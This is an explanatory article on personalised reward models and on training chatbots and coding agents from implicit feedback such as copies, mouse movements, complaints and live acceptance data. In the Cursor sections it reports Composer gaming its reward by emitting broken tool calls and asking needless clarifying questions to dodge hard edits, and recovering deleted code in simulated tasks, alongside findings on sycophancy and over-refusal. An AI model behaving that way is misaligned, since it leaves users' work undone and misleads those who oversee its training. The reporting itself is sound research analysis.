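The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose one function measures warmth and the other brevity. A long, affectionate toast scores 3 for warmth and 1 for brevity, and a short, dry one scores 1 for warmth and 2 for brevity. Someone with weights of 0.8 for warmth and 0.2 for brevity gives the long toast 2.6 and the short one 1.2. Someone with the weights reversed gives them 1.4 and 1.8. In practice, the learned functions have no names, and nobody may be able to tell what each one measures.

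For a new user, the system keeps the basic functions fixed and estimates only the weights. This is called a low-rank model, because a large table of people and outputs reduces to a few numbers for each. Bose and colleagues tested how well different models predicted the choices of people who weren't in the training data:

| Data | New people | Labels from each | One shared scale | Variational | Low-rank |
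|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM conversations | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 labels per training annotator | 20 | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 labels per training annotator | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| Simulated people, very different tastes | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Simulated people, similar tastes | 1,000 | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 96.1% |

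PRISM contains the ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to chatbots' answers in live conversations. A gain of ten percentage points from about four labels is remarkable, and it should be replicated before anyone relies on it. On the Reddit summaries, the gain fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 with more training data from other annotators. Part of the 6.2-point gain may therefore have come from using scarce data more efficiently, which matters less to a company with millions of users.

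Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, consider PRISM too small to model individuals well. They compared eight methods on other data and found that the benefit of personalization depended mainly on how much people disagreed. In the Reddit data, a simple majority vote agreed with each of the five busiest annotators 81% to 87% of the time, so personalization could add little. When simulated users were designed to have opposite tastes, the gap between methods reached 36%.

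They also gave new simulated users 30, 100 or 300 labels. The best method was nearly as accurate as separate reward models trained on each user's full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user barely improved on the shared scale. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared scale failed to capture this user's preferences, a separate model captured them, and a method that combined personal and shared learning captured them only partly.

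Other projects try to reduce the number of labels needed or use them better. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) fits a new user's weights with logistic regression on a few dozen ranked pairs. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains common starting weights to adapt well to each person. For each person in the training data, the system adjusts these weights using a few of that person's choices and tests the result on the person's other choices. It then changes the starting weights so that the next adjustment works better, with more emphasis on people whose choices are hard to predict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines low-rank weights with a distribution like the variational encoder's, so that its estimate for a user who has made only a few choices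 stays uncertain.

Preference labels may not be the best evidence. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks candidate texts by comparing them with the user's past writing. On three datasets, this method matched the variational model without using any preference labels. But the test measured how closely the selected text overlapped with a reference text, not whether the user liked it. The variational model was the strongest personal reward model in that comparison, but it did no better than a shared scale in several of the tests by Bose and colleagues. Neither result shows which method is best in general.

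### Collecting choices that reveal differences

No method can learn a preference that the available choices never reveal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would welcome a reply about faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, people's votes can't show which kind they would prefer.

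The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in all, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to express different values, such as tradition or individual freedom. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. For 60% to 80% of the prompts, none of a model's four answers leaned towards tradition or towards economic and physical security.

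Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" worked better than sampling from all 21 models. The share of answer sets with at least one traditional option rose from 15% to 60%. Four standard training methods could then learn preferences they had largely missed. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 answer sets, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers.

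*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that a system needs people whose preferences differ in ways that would change which answer it recommends. Recruiting from more countries doesn't by itself provide these differences. If younger and older users write differently but want the same toast, the reward model learns nothing about toasts from their difference in age.

### Stereotypes, agreement and shared standards

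A personal reward built from four choices has to infer the user's other preferences from those of other people. Suppose 80% of people who prefer short answers also prefer blunt ones. A user who picks a few short answers will soon get blunt ones too, which will be a mistake for one in five of these users. Even if the system has never collected the user's age, sex or nationality, it has still treated them as a typical member of a group.

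Defenders of these methods can reply that the alternatives are cruder. Bose and colleagues criticise systems that sort people into preset demographic or personality types, because people within a type differ. The survey by Zhang and colleagues supports this criticism, since a national default would be wrong for many people in every country. Continuous weights can also change as people make more choices, and a variational model can be used to select the questions where its uncertainty is greatest. In a simulated control task, Poddar and colleagues reached the same performance with half as many questions by choosing the most informative ones.

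That reply works only if the user keeps getting real alternatives. An assistant that has inferred that someone likes bluntness may stop offering gentle answers, and then the person's choices can't correct the inference. Low-rank models can also describe a new person only as a mixture of the basic functions they have learned. If someone wants something that none of those functions measures, the model will approximate their preferences poorly, however many labels they provide.

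A personal reward may also favour agreement. If someone consistently picks answers that endorse his opinions, a model that predicts his choices well will score endorsement highly. Pooling votes offers some protection because people with opposite opinions reward opposite answers, but a chatbot can still learn to agree with whatever opinion a prompt reveals. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that putting a matching user profile before a question raised unwarranted agreement in all 14 models they tested, by about seven percentage points on average. The models read these profiles as text rather than training on them as rewards, so the evidence for personal rewards is indirect.

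*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) points out that models can adapt to a user in many ways without taking the user's side. A developer could let personal weights control length, tone and technical detail while a shared reward covers accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a question calls for correction. This is easier for a question about the number of days in February than for career advice, where deciding which risks to mention is a matter of both tone and substance.

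Any such division requires someone to decide what isn't open to personal choice. Dong and colleagues show the risk of leaving that decision to the data. They took a reward model already trained to recognise safe answers and sound reasoning, then adapted it to individual users. On the simulated data with strong disagreement, the adapted model predicted those users' choices better but lost up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. On the Reddit summaries, where people mostly agreed, it lost almost nothing. The losses occurred because training on a narrow set of personal choices overwrote some of what the model had learned before, not because anyone had asked for worse reasoning.

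A developer can reduce that loss by keeping a fixed reward for safety and correctness alongside the personal one. But the weight on the fixed reward depends on a judgment about how far one person's wishes should count, which can't be learned from the personal data. Most people would accept that drug doses should be accurate whatever the user prefers. Whether a reply to someone in mourning should mention God is much more plausibly up to the user, and there are many cases in between.

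Some outputs also affect people other than the user. A reward model can fit the brother's taste perfectly, but his sister's guests also have to listen to the toast. Even with a perfect model for each guest, someone would still have to choose between toasts A and B if 55% of the guests ranked the toasts A, B, C and the rest ranked them B, C, A.

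## Reading preference from what users do and write next

Unlike the guests in that vote, who would have compared the toasts, the brother reads only one, then copies it, types another message or closes the window. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of users who leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at 1% to 3%. To learn from everyone else, developers need implicit feedback, which means inferring what people liked from what they did or wrote next.

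### Why a copy is not a preference label

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

Y = Y\* × T

Y is 1 if the log records a copy and 0 if it doesn't. Y\* is 1 if the user liked the answer. T is 1 if the user would copy an answer they liked, for instance because they need the text somewhere else, and 0 if they wouldn't. The same formula can describe clicks, shares and accepted edits.

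When a user copies an answer, both hidden variables are 1, meaning that the user liked the answer and had somewhere to paste it. A user who doesn't copy it may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had nowhere to paste it.

Suppose 60% of an assistant's factual answers and 60% of its casual chat replies are good, and nobody copies a bad one. Users copy half of the good factual answers but only 5% of the good chat replies, so the copy rates are 30% and 3%. A trainer who treats every uncopied answer as disliked will get a reward model that scores chat ten times lower, even though the same share of both is good.

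Out of 100 factual answers, users leave 70 uncopied, and 30 of those (43%) are good. Out of 100 chat replies, they leave 97 uncopied, and 57 of those (59%) are good, so an uncopied chat reply is more likely to be good than bad.

Some of this error cancels out in training, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. The error does more harm when those answers differ in how easily people can use them elsewhere. When someone asks how to raise a problem with their manager, for example, one answer might be a ready-made email and another a list of questions to think about first. If people like the two equally but copy 50% of the emails they like and 5% of the lists, the email gets ten times the reward on average, and the policy learns to write emails.

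Even copying a response doesn't prove that the user liked it. People click by mistake, and someone might copy a terrible toast to show a friend. Wang and colleagues assume that every copy signals liking and leave mistaken clicks to later work.

### Filling in the missing labels

Positive-unlabelled data has confirmed positives but no confirmed negatives. The usual methods assume that every unlabelled item has the same chance of being a hidden positive, but in the example that chance is 43% for one kind of answer and 59% for the other. Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, estimates this chance separately for each answer.

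The method divides answers into four groups, according to whether the user liked the answer and whether they would act on one they liked. Every copied answer belongs to the liked and active group. An uncopied answer could belong to any of the other three, and with the true rates from the example the probabilities are:

| Group | Uncopied factual answer | Uncopied chat reply |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, user passive | 43% | 59% |
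| Disliked, user active | 29% | 2% |
| Disliked, user passive | 29% | 39% |

Since nobody knows the true rates, two small networks estimate them from the prompt and answer. One outputs *y*, the probability that the user likes the answer, and the other outputs *t*, the probability that the user would act. The chance that an uncopied answer was liked is then

*w* = *y*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *yt*)

For a copied answer, *w* is 1. The liking network trains on the loss

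loss = −*w* log *y* − (1 − *w*) log(1 − *y*)

An uncopied factual answer therefore counts as 43% of a liked example and 57% of a disliked one. The acting network has a matching loss, which uses the probability that the user was active. At each step, the method calculates the group probabilities from the current estimates and holds them fixed while it updates both networks. After training, the liking network serves as the reward model.

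Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with known labels, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. Treating uncopied answers as disliked explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true labels. The best of 14 other methods on each dataset explained 28%, 48% and 75%, and ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%. Existing methods could therefore provide most of ImplicitRM's improvement.

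The researchers also trained two small language models using rewards from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. On one set of harmful prompts, a judge model rated 88% of the larger model's responses as safe after training with the researchers' method, compared with 77% after training on the naive reward and 84% with the best competing method.

The test of which components matter is hard to interpret. One variant assumes that users never like an answer they don't copy. Its loss for liking should therefore be identical to the naive method's, yet the variant explained 68% of the variation on the safety data, compared with 55% for the naive method. Either the description of the variant or its result must be wrong.

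### Separating liking from willingness to act

Wang and colleagues prove that if the group probabilities are right, their loss equals, on average, the loss a trainer would calculate from people's true likes. But those probabilities come from the same networks that are trained with this loss, so the proof assumes much of what the method has to learn.

The chat replies in the example have a copy rate of 3%. A 60% chance of liking and a 5% chance of acting would produce that rate, but so would 5% and 60%, or 30% and 10%. These pairs all fit the log equally well, so the updates leave any of them unchanged. If both estimates start at 50% and the networks receive only the kind of request as input, each estimate converges to the square root of the copy rate, which is 17% for chat and 55% for factual questions. The tenfold error shrinks to about threefold, and more data of the same kind would not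 remove the remaining error.

The real networks take the full text as input, which could help if liking and acting depend on different features of it, but no one can confirm from the log that they do. The derivation also assumes that liking and acting are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, but this assumption doesn't rule out any of the pairs above.

Search engines had this problem long before chatbots. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) splits a result's click rate into the chance that people look at its position on the page and how good the result is. Analysts can estimate the effect of position if the same result sometimes appears first and sometimes fifth. But *Identifiability Matters* (2023) shows that they can recover relevance only up to a common multiplier, and only if the data connect the different viewing conditions, which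 large real-world logs can fail to do. *A General Framework for Pairwise Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) adds that whether people look at a result isn't independent of its relevance when the engine puts results that suit the user in the most visible places.

Chat is harder because users' willingness to copy a reply depends on the reply as well as where it appears. A developer could make progress by asking a random sample of chat users whether they liked a reply they hadn't copied. If people like 60% of replies and copy 5% of those, they copy 3% of all replies, the same as if they like 5% and copy 60% of those. But 59% of the sample would say yes in the first case, compared with 2% in the second.

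The experiments did not test whether ImplicitRM can cope with such differences, because Wang and colleagues simulated the users. A simulated user copies every liked answer and half of the disliked ones. The researchers then hide copies at random to adjust the share of liked answers with a visible copy, so a liked chat reply is as likely to have one as a liked factual answer. The safety test also defines liking by how little harm an answer could do, but a real person who asks how to hide malware from antivirus software would probably copy the harmful answer.

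### Mouse and eye movements

A developer can record more of what people do while they read. Chang and colleagues had 59 paid crowd workers ask chatbots 1,336 questions about topics they had heard of but didn't know well. In 695 comparisons, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

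From these recordings, the researchers calculated features such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point reached. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the stated preference. People tended to prefer the answer they had read further into. Mouse data were most informative for long answers, because people had to scroll through them. On short answers, mouse and gaze were only weakly related.

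Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, without a separate reward model during training. GPT-4.1-mini scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Source of preferences | Accuracy | Gain in score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 55.5% | 0.12 |
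| Selected features, without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Selected features, without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Selected features, mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| All features | 60.7% | – |
| Workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

The abstract reports that accuracy rose from 55% to 64% and that the gain from training nearly tripled, but those two results come from different versions of the predictor. The 64% is probably too high because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 60.7%, about five points better than text alone.

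It is also strange that training on predicted preferences worked better than training on the preferences the workers stated. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the training method's use of confidence levels, which the predictions had and the stated preferences lacked. If so, part of the 0.35 comes from the training method. Their human check covered only 30 prompts and one of the eight models.

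The workers knew they would have to choose between the answers, and ordinary users might behave differently. Some features were measured while the workers were recording their choice. Someone who spends a long time on an answer may also be confused by it. The predictor needs reading behaviour as input, so it can't score the seven toasts the brother never saw. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

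### What the next message reveals

A user's next message can explain what was wrong with an answer, which a mouse movement can't. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states the premise behind learning from such messages, which is that after a user gives feedback, the next answer will on average satisfy them more than the last one did. This may not hold in every conversation, because the model may misunderstand the feedback, the user's goals may change, or the message may just move the task forward.

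*The Verification Horizon* (2026) infers approval and rejection from users' conversations with a coding assistant. Immediately adding a new requirement counts as accepting the last result, and restating the same requirement in different words counts as rejecting it. The first inference can be wrong, because a user might quietly fix the code before moving on. The system separately records whether the user's judgment was fair, since people sometimes reject work that followed their instructions.

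Researchers disagree about how much feedback conversations contain, even when they study the same collection. WildChat is a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify the messages. Excluding opening requests, about 36% of messages were further attempts that included feedback, and fewer than 2% were praise. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, found negative feedback in 17% of a sample of 10,000 follow-ups and positive feedback in 1%. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the second messages.

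Part of the difference comes from how feedback is defined. Jin and colleagues count refinements and clarifications as feedback, while Peng and colleagues looked for an explicit reaction. Jin and colleagues also read a request for more details as a sign of dissatisfaction, but Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as positive engagement. A user who asks for more about the history of wedding toasts could therefore lower the answer's reward in one system and raise it in the other.

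Automatic classifiers add their own errors. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

### A reward model built from replies

Peng and colleagues sorted replies into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discarded the ambiguous middle level. This left about 186,000 examples with scores from 1 to 4. Their reward model, WildReward, predicts the chance that a reaction will be above each of the lower levels:

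reward = 1 + P(score above 1) + P(score above 2) + P(score above 3)

If those chances are 90%, 60% and 10%, the reward is 2.6. The scale has fixed end points, which scores from comparisons lack, so rewards for different prompts are easier to compare. But the rewards are based only on people who reacted. If programmers complain about bad answers more readily than people who ask for stories, code will get lower rewards than stories of the same quality.

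On a benchmark where style and length can mislead, WildReward chose the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On a benchmark of human preferences it scored 62.5%, slightly below the best conventional score of 64.6%. Using WildReward to choose training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B raised that model's average score across six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose them.

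A small number of unfair complaints had a large effect on the reward model. The team found 572 cases in which users had objected to a justified refusal, and stopped counting these objections against the chatbot. This correction raised the smaller WildReward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on sensitive requests that a chatbot should refuse. It also made the model much more likely to favour needless refusals, so its accuracy on normal requests fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

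### Rewriting answers after a complaint

Another approach uses the content of a complaint to write a better answer. Liu and colleagues collected user replies that expressed dissatisfaction from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from the Chatbot Arena website. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new answers to the original requests, either from scratch or using the old answer and the complaint. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the new answers, using 20,000 conversations each time.

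They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 longer tasks from WildBench, which come from real users. The results for models trained on WildChat were:

| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
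| Requests that drew complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst results of any trained model on WildBench. With the LMSYS conversations, it helped only one of the two models on MT-Bench and again hurt both on WildBench. Mistral's large improvement over its starting point came mostly from imitating a stronger model, since training on that model's answers to random requests produced it too.

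Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely. The training data would encourage this guessing because the new answers meet wishes that users stated only in their complaints.

A different problem with learning from praise is that users often praised a model for answering a request it should have refused. Prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than random ones. Training Vicuna simply by encouraging praised answers and discouraging criticised ones lowered its WildBench score with both sets of conversations.

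Jin and colleagues also rewrite answers after complaints, but they train the model with DPO to prefer the rewrite over the original. Each pair comes with a profile of the user, which a language model generates from that person's earlier conversations. The profile serves the same purpose as the latent vector in a personal reward model, but it is written as text. For requests without feedback, the model generates 64 candidate answers, and a reward model that also takes the profile as input selects the best and worst as a training pair.

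The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B and had OpenAI's o3 compare the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones from the point of view of 100 users. The starting model won 32.5% of the comparisons. Training on rewrites that used the user's complaint raised this to 52.0%, and training on profile-based rewards raised it to 51.3%. But training on rewrites of the same answers made without the complaint raised it to 46.3%, and training on rewards without a profile raised it to 47.9%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on what the individual user had said.

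The profiles made more difference when o3 judged only how well an answer suited the user. Rewards that used profiles led to a win rate of 61.0%, compared with 52.7% for rewards that didn't. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with no user histories, the scores were 77.9% with profiles and 77.0% without. Ten people also compared anonymous answers and preferred the trained models to the starting model more than 70% of the time, though they hadn't written the requests themselves.

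A reward model filtered out rewrites that scored below the original, and a further check removed low-quality data. Without this filtering, the gain on the user evaluation fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The method therefore relies heavily on a conventional reward model to select which complaints to learn from.

In the training conversations, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. Some complaints may therefore be about mistakes that the new answers don't contain.

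In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users pointed out where a solution went wrong but didn't correct it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users knew where the errors were because people had already checked each step, which an ordinary user asking for help often can't do.

### Learning from the reply word by word

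*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's reply without writing a new answer or training a reward model. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words.

The method shows the model the same request again, this time with the complaint attached, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word, or token, of its old answer. With *x* for the conversation so far, *o* for the user's reply and *y*ᵢ for the token at position *i*, the advantage of that token is

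*A*ᵢ = log( π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier tokens) )

Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 60% before seeing the complaint and 3% after. The comma's advantage is log(0.05), or about −3, so training makes it much less likely. If "YES" rises from 70% to 77%, its advantage is about 0.1, and training slightly reinforces it. A single reward for the whole answer could not distinguish the comma from "YES" in this way. The researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns from its own behaviour after seeing the reply.

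They trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations. These came from a curated 3% of the collection, selected for signs of feedback. The researchers then repeated the training for one model, Qwen3-8B, with the same number of randomly chosen conversations:

| Benchmark | Before training | Curated conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
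| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Difficult prompts, mainly mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small but broad with curated data and mostly disappeared with random data. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the difficult prompts. Training it to imitate the logged answers instead cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the benefit did not come from copying the older models' answers.

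The method can also adapt to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers suitable for beginners, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its behaviour. Real users would be less consistent, and the same language model both simulated this user and judged the answers.

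Luo and colleagues also avoid turning feedback into a score. They train a model to produce an answer given both the request and the feedback that the answer received. If *c* is the feedback, the model learns

π(*y*|*x*, *c*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) · P(*c*|*x*, *y*)

A developer can then ask for an answer that would be praised for particular qualities, such as being correct and concise. The model can learn from mixed feedback without anyone deciding whether the feedback was positive or negative overall. In pilot experiments, this approach matched or beat methods that use numerical rewards, including GRPO.

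Real users can still give feedback only on answers they see. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to predict how a user would respond to each of its drafts before it shows one. A simulated user replies to the drafts it discards, so the quality of those training examples depends on the quality of the simulation.

Unrelated replies have little effect on self-distillation. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. But Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself tell a harmless reply from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. It also has no independent check on users' honest mistakes. If a user insists that there are 28 days from 1 February to 1 March 2028, and the model accepts this when it rereads the question with that reply, training will make the correct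 answer of 29 less likely.

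## Products trained on acceptance and reactions

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on old conversation logs and tested personalisation on simulated users. A company with a live product can instead collect reactions to its current model and retrain on them. It can then run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares their behaviour. Cursor has published results for an autocomplete model and a coding agent, and Meta has done so for a general chatbot and a set of role-playing characters.

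### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs after every keystroke and cursor movement, more than 400 million times a day. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignore it and carry on typing. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how they had trained the model to interrupt less. (SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed the editor Grok Build, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.)

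Wrong suggestions are distracting, so even a perfect model should show nothing when the code gives no clue to what the programmer will do next. One solution is a separate filter. In 2022 a programmer who examined GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, found that it calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%.

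Jackson and colleagues wanted Tab itself to learn when to stay silent. They explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Suppose a model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making no suggestion. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance then earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The best policy is to make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. For a threshold of *c*, the rewards would be 1 − *c* for acceptance and −*c* for rejection. A 25% threshold means that one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones, and we can't tell from the log of acceptances whether that ratio is right. Cursor's real reward also takes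 into account the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Training follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model raises the average reward fastest. Write *s* for the state of the code, *a* for what the model does and *r* for the reward. Then

∇(average reward) = average of *r* · ∇ log π(*a*|*s*)

where ∇ log π(*a*|*s*) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. An acceptance pushes the model towards repeating the suggestion, and a rejection pushes it a third as hard the other way. Silence has a reward of 0, so it causes no push of its own. But when a rejection makes a suggestion less likely, some of the lost probability goes to silence.

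Tab needs no reward model because every suggestion it shows gets a real response. But the formula works only for actions sampled from the current model, so Cursor has to release each update to users before it can calculate the next one. At the time of the post, a round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and programmers typed about as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

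A filter could have produced almost the same figures. Removing 21% of the suggestions, if nobody would have accepted any of them, would have raised the accept rate by 27% without improving the rest. Cursor wanted fewer interruptions, and that is a benefit, but the figures don't show that the suggestions themselves got better. They also don't show whether programmers soon deleted the accepted code, finished their work sooner, or would have found any of the withheld suggestions useful. If the model stops offering a certain kind of suggestion, nobody can accept one, so the log can't show whether programmers would have wanted it.

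This kind of training also requires a definition of rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open re-creation of the method. Its software records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends twelve seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it would therefore count as having rejected it.

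### Avoiding tasks that might fail

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry out a request. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, its main reinforcement learning happens in simulated sessions, where it attempts each problem several times. A simulation can reproduce the computer fairly well, but not the person directing the work. In March 2026 Cursor described how it also trains Composer on live use, producing a new version about every five hours.

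Each cycle uses billions of tokens of interaction. The short cycle matters because reactions to an older model are a less reliable guide to the current one, and training on them makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Before releasing the new version, Cursor runs tests that include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. These tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench.

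In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that persisted in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't give starting rates or margins of error, or say whether these changes are relative or in percentage points. Response time also fell by 10.3%, which alone might have reduced complaints. A lasting edit is better evidence than a keypress because the programmer has had time to run the code, but an edit can also last because nobody looked at it again.

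Neither measure shows whether programmers saved time, and programmers may misjudge this themselves. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects. They estimated that Cursor made them 20% more productive, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the experiment still shows that people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

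Live training also taught Composer to avoid difficult work. An agent acts through tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command, and sometimes a call contains an error that prevents it from running. Cursor originally discarded these examples. Suppose a good edit scores 1 and a bad one scores −1. If Composer has a 20% chance of getting a task right, attempting it scores −0.6 on average, whereas a broken call effectively scores 0. Composer therefore learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

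Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, any attempt with some chance of success is better than a broken call.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Some questions are useful, such as asking whether a count of days should include both end dates when the programmer hasn't said. But because of a quirk in the reward, which the post doesn't explain, asking never became the worse choice. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

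In both behaviours, Composer held back when success was unlikely, as Cursor had trained Tab to do. Cursor had chosen the threshold for Tab, but it had accidentally left Composer two unpenalised alternatives to a difficult edit. The same tendency could inflate the figure for lasting edits if that figure is a share of the edits made, because a larger share will survive if an agent attempts only safe edits. The number of tasks that users completed would help to rule this out.

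A penalty at the end of a long session also does little to correct one bad tool call among hundreds. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used a method much like the self-distillation of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but replaced the user's complaint with a short hint from the developer, such as a list of the available tools. Cursor inserts the hint where the mistake occurred, and it affects the training of that turn only.

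### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues give another argument for their claim that live users help expose cheating. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition improves the model, and every attempted cheat becomes a bug report.

Cursor based Composer's reward on logged behaviour. Composer could avoid difficult edits by making broken calls or asking clarifying questions, and both improved its reward while making it less useful. Programmers presumably noticed when a broken call left their task undone, but their annoyance couldn't lower the reward because Cursor had discarded those examples. The reward also didn't prevent a drop in edits, and Cursor found the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits.

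Simulations are also better protected than the argument suggests. Monitoring detected Composer 2.5 recovering deleted code in simulated tasks, just as it detected the needless questions in live use.

Real users can object to failures that no designer thought to test for, but only if they notice them in time. A date function that fails only in 2100 will stay in the code and count as a success. Jackson and colleagues call reward hacking a bigger risk in live training because the model can exploit a mistake anywhere from data collection to reward calculation. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows it to correct such a mistake within a day, but also allows the mistake to reach users that quickly.

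### Teaching a chatbot to attract hearts

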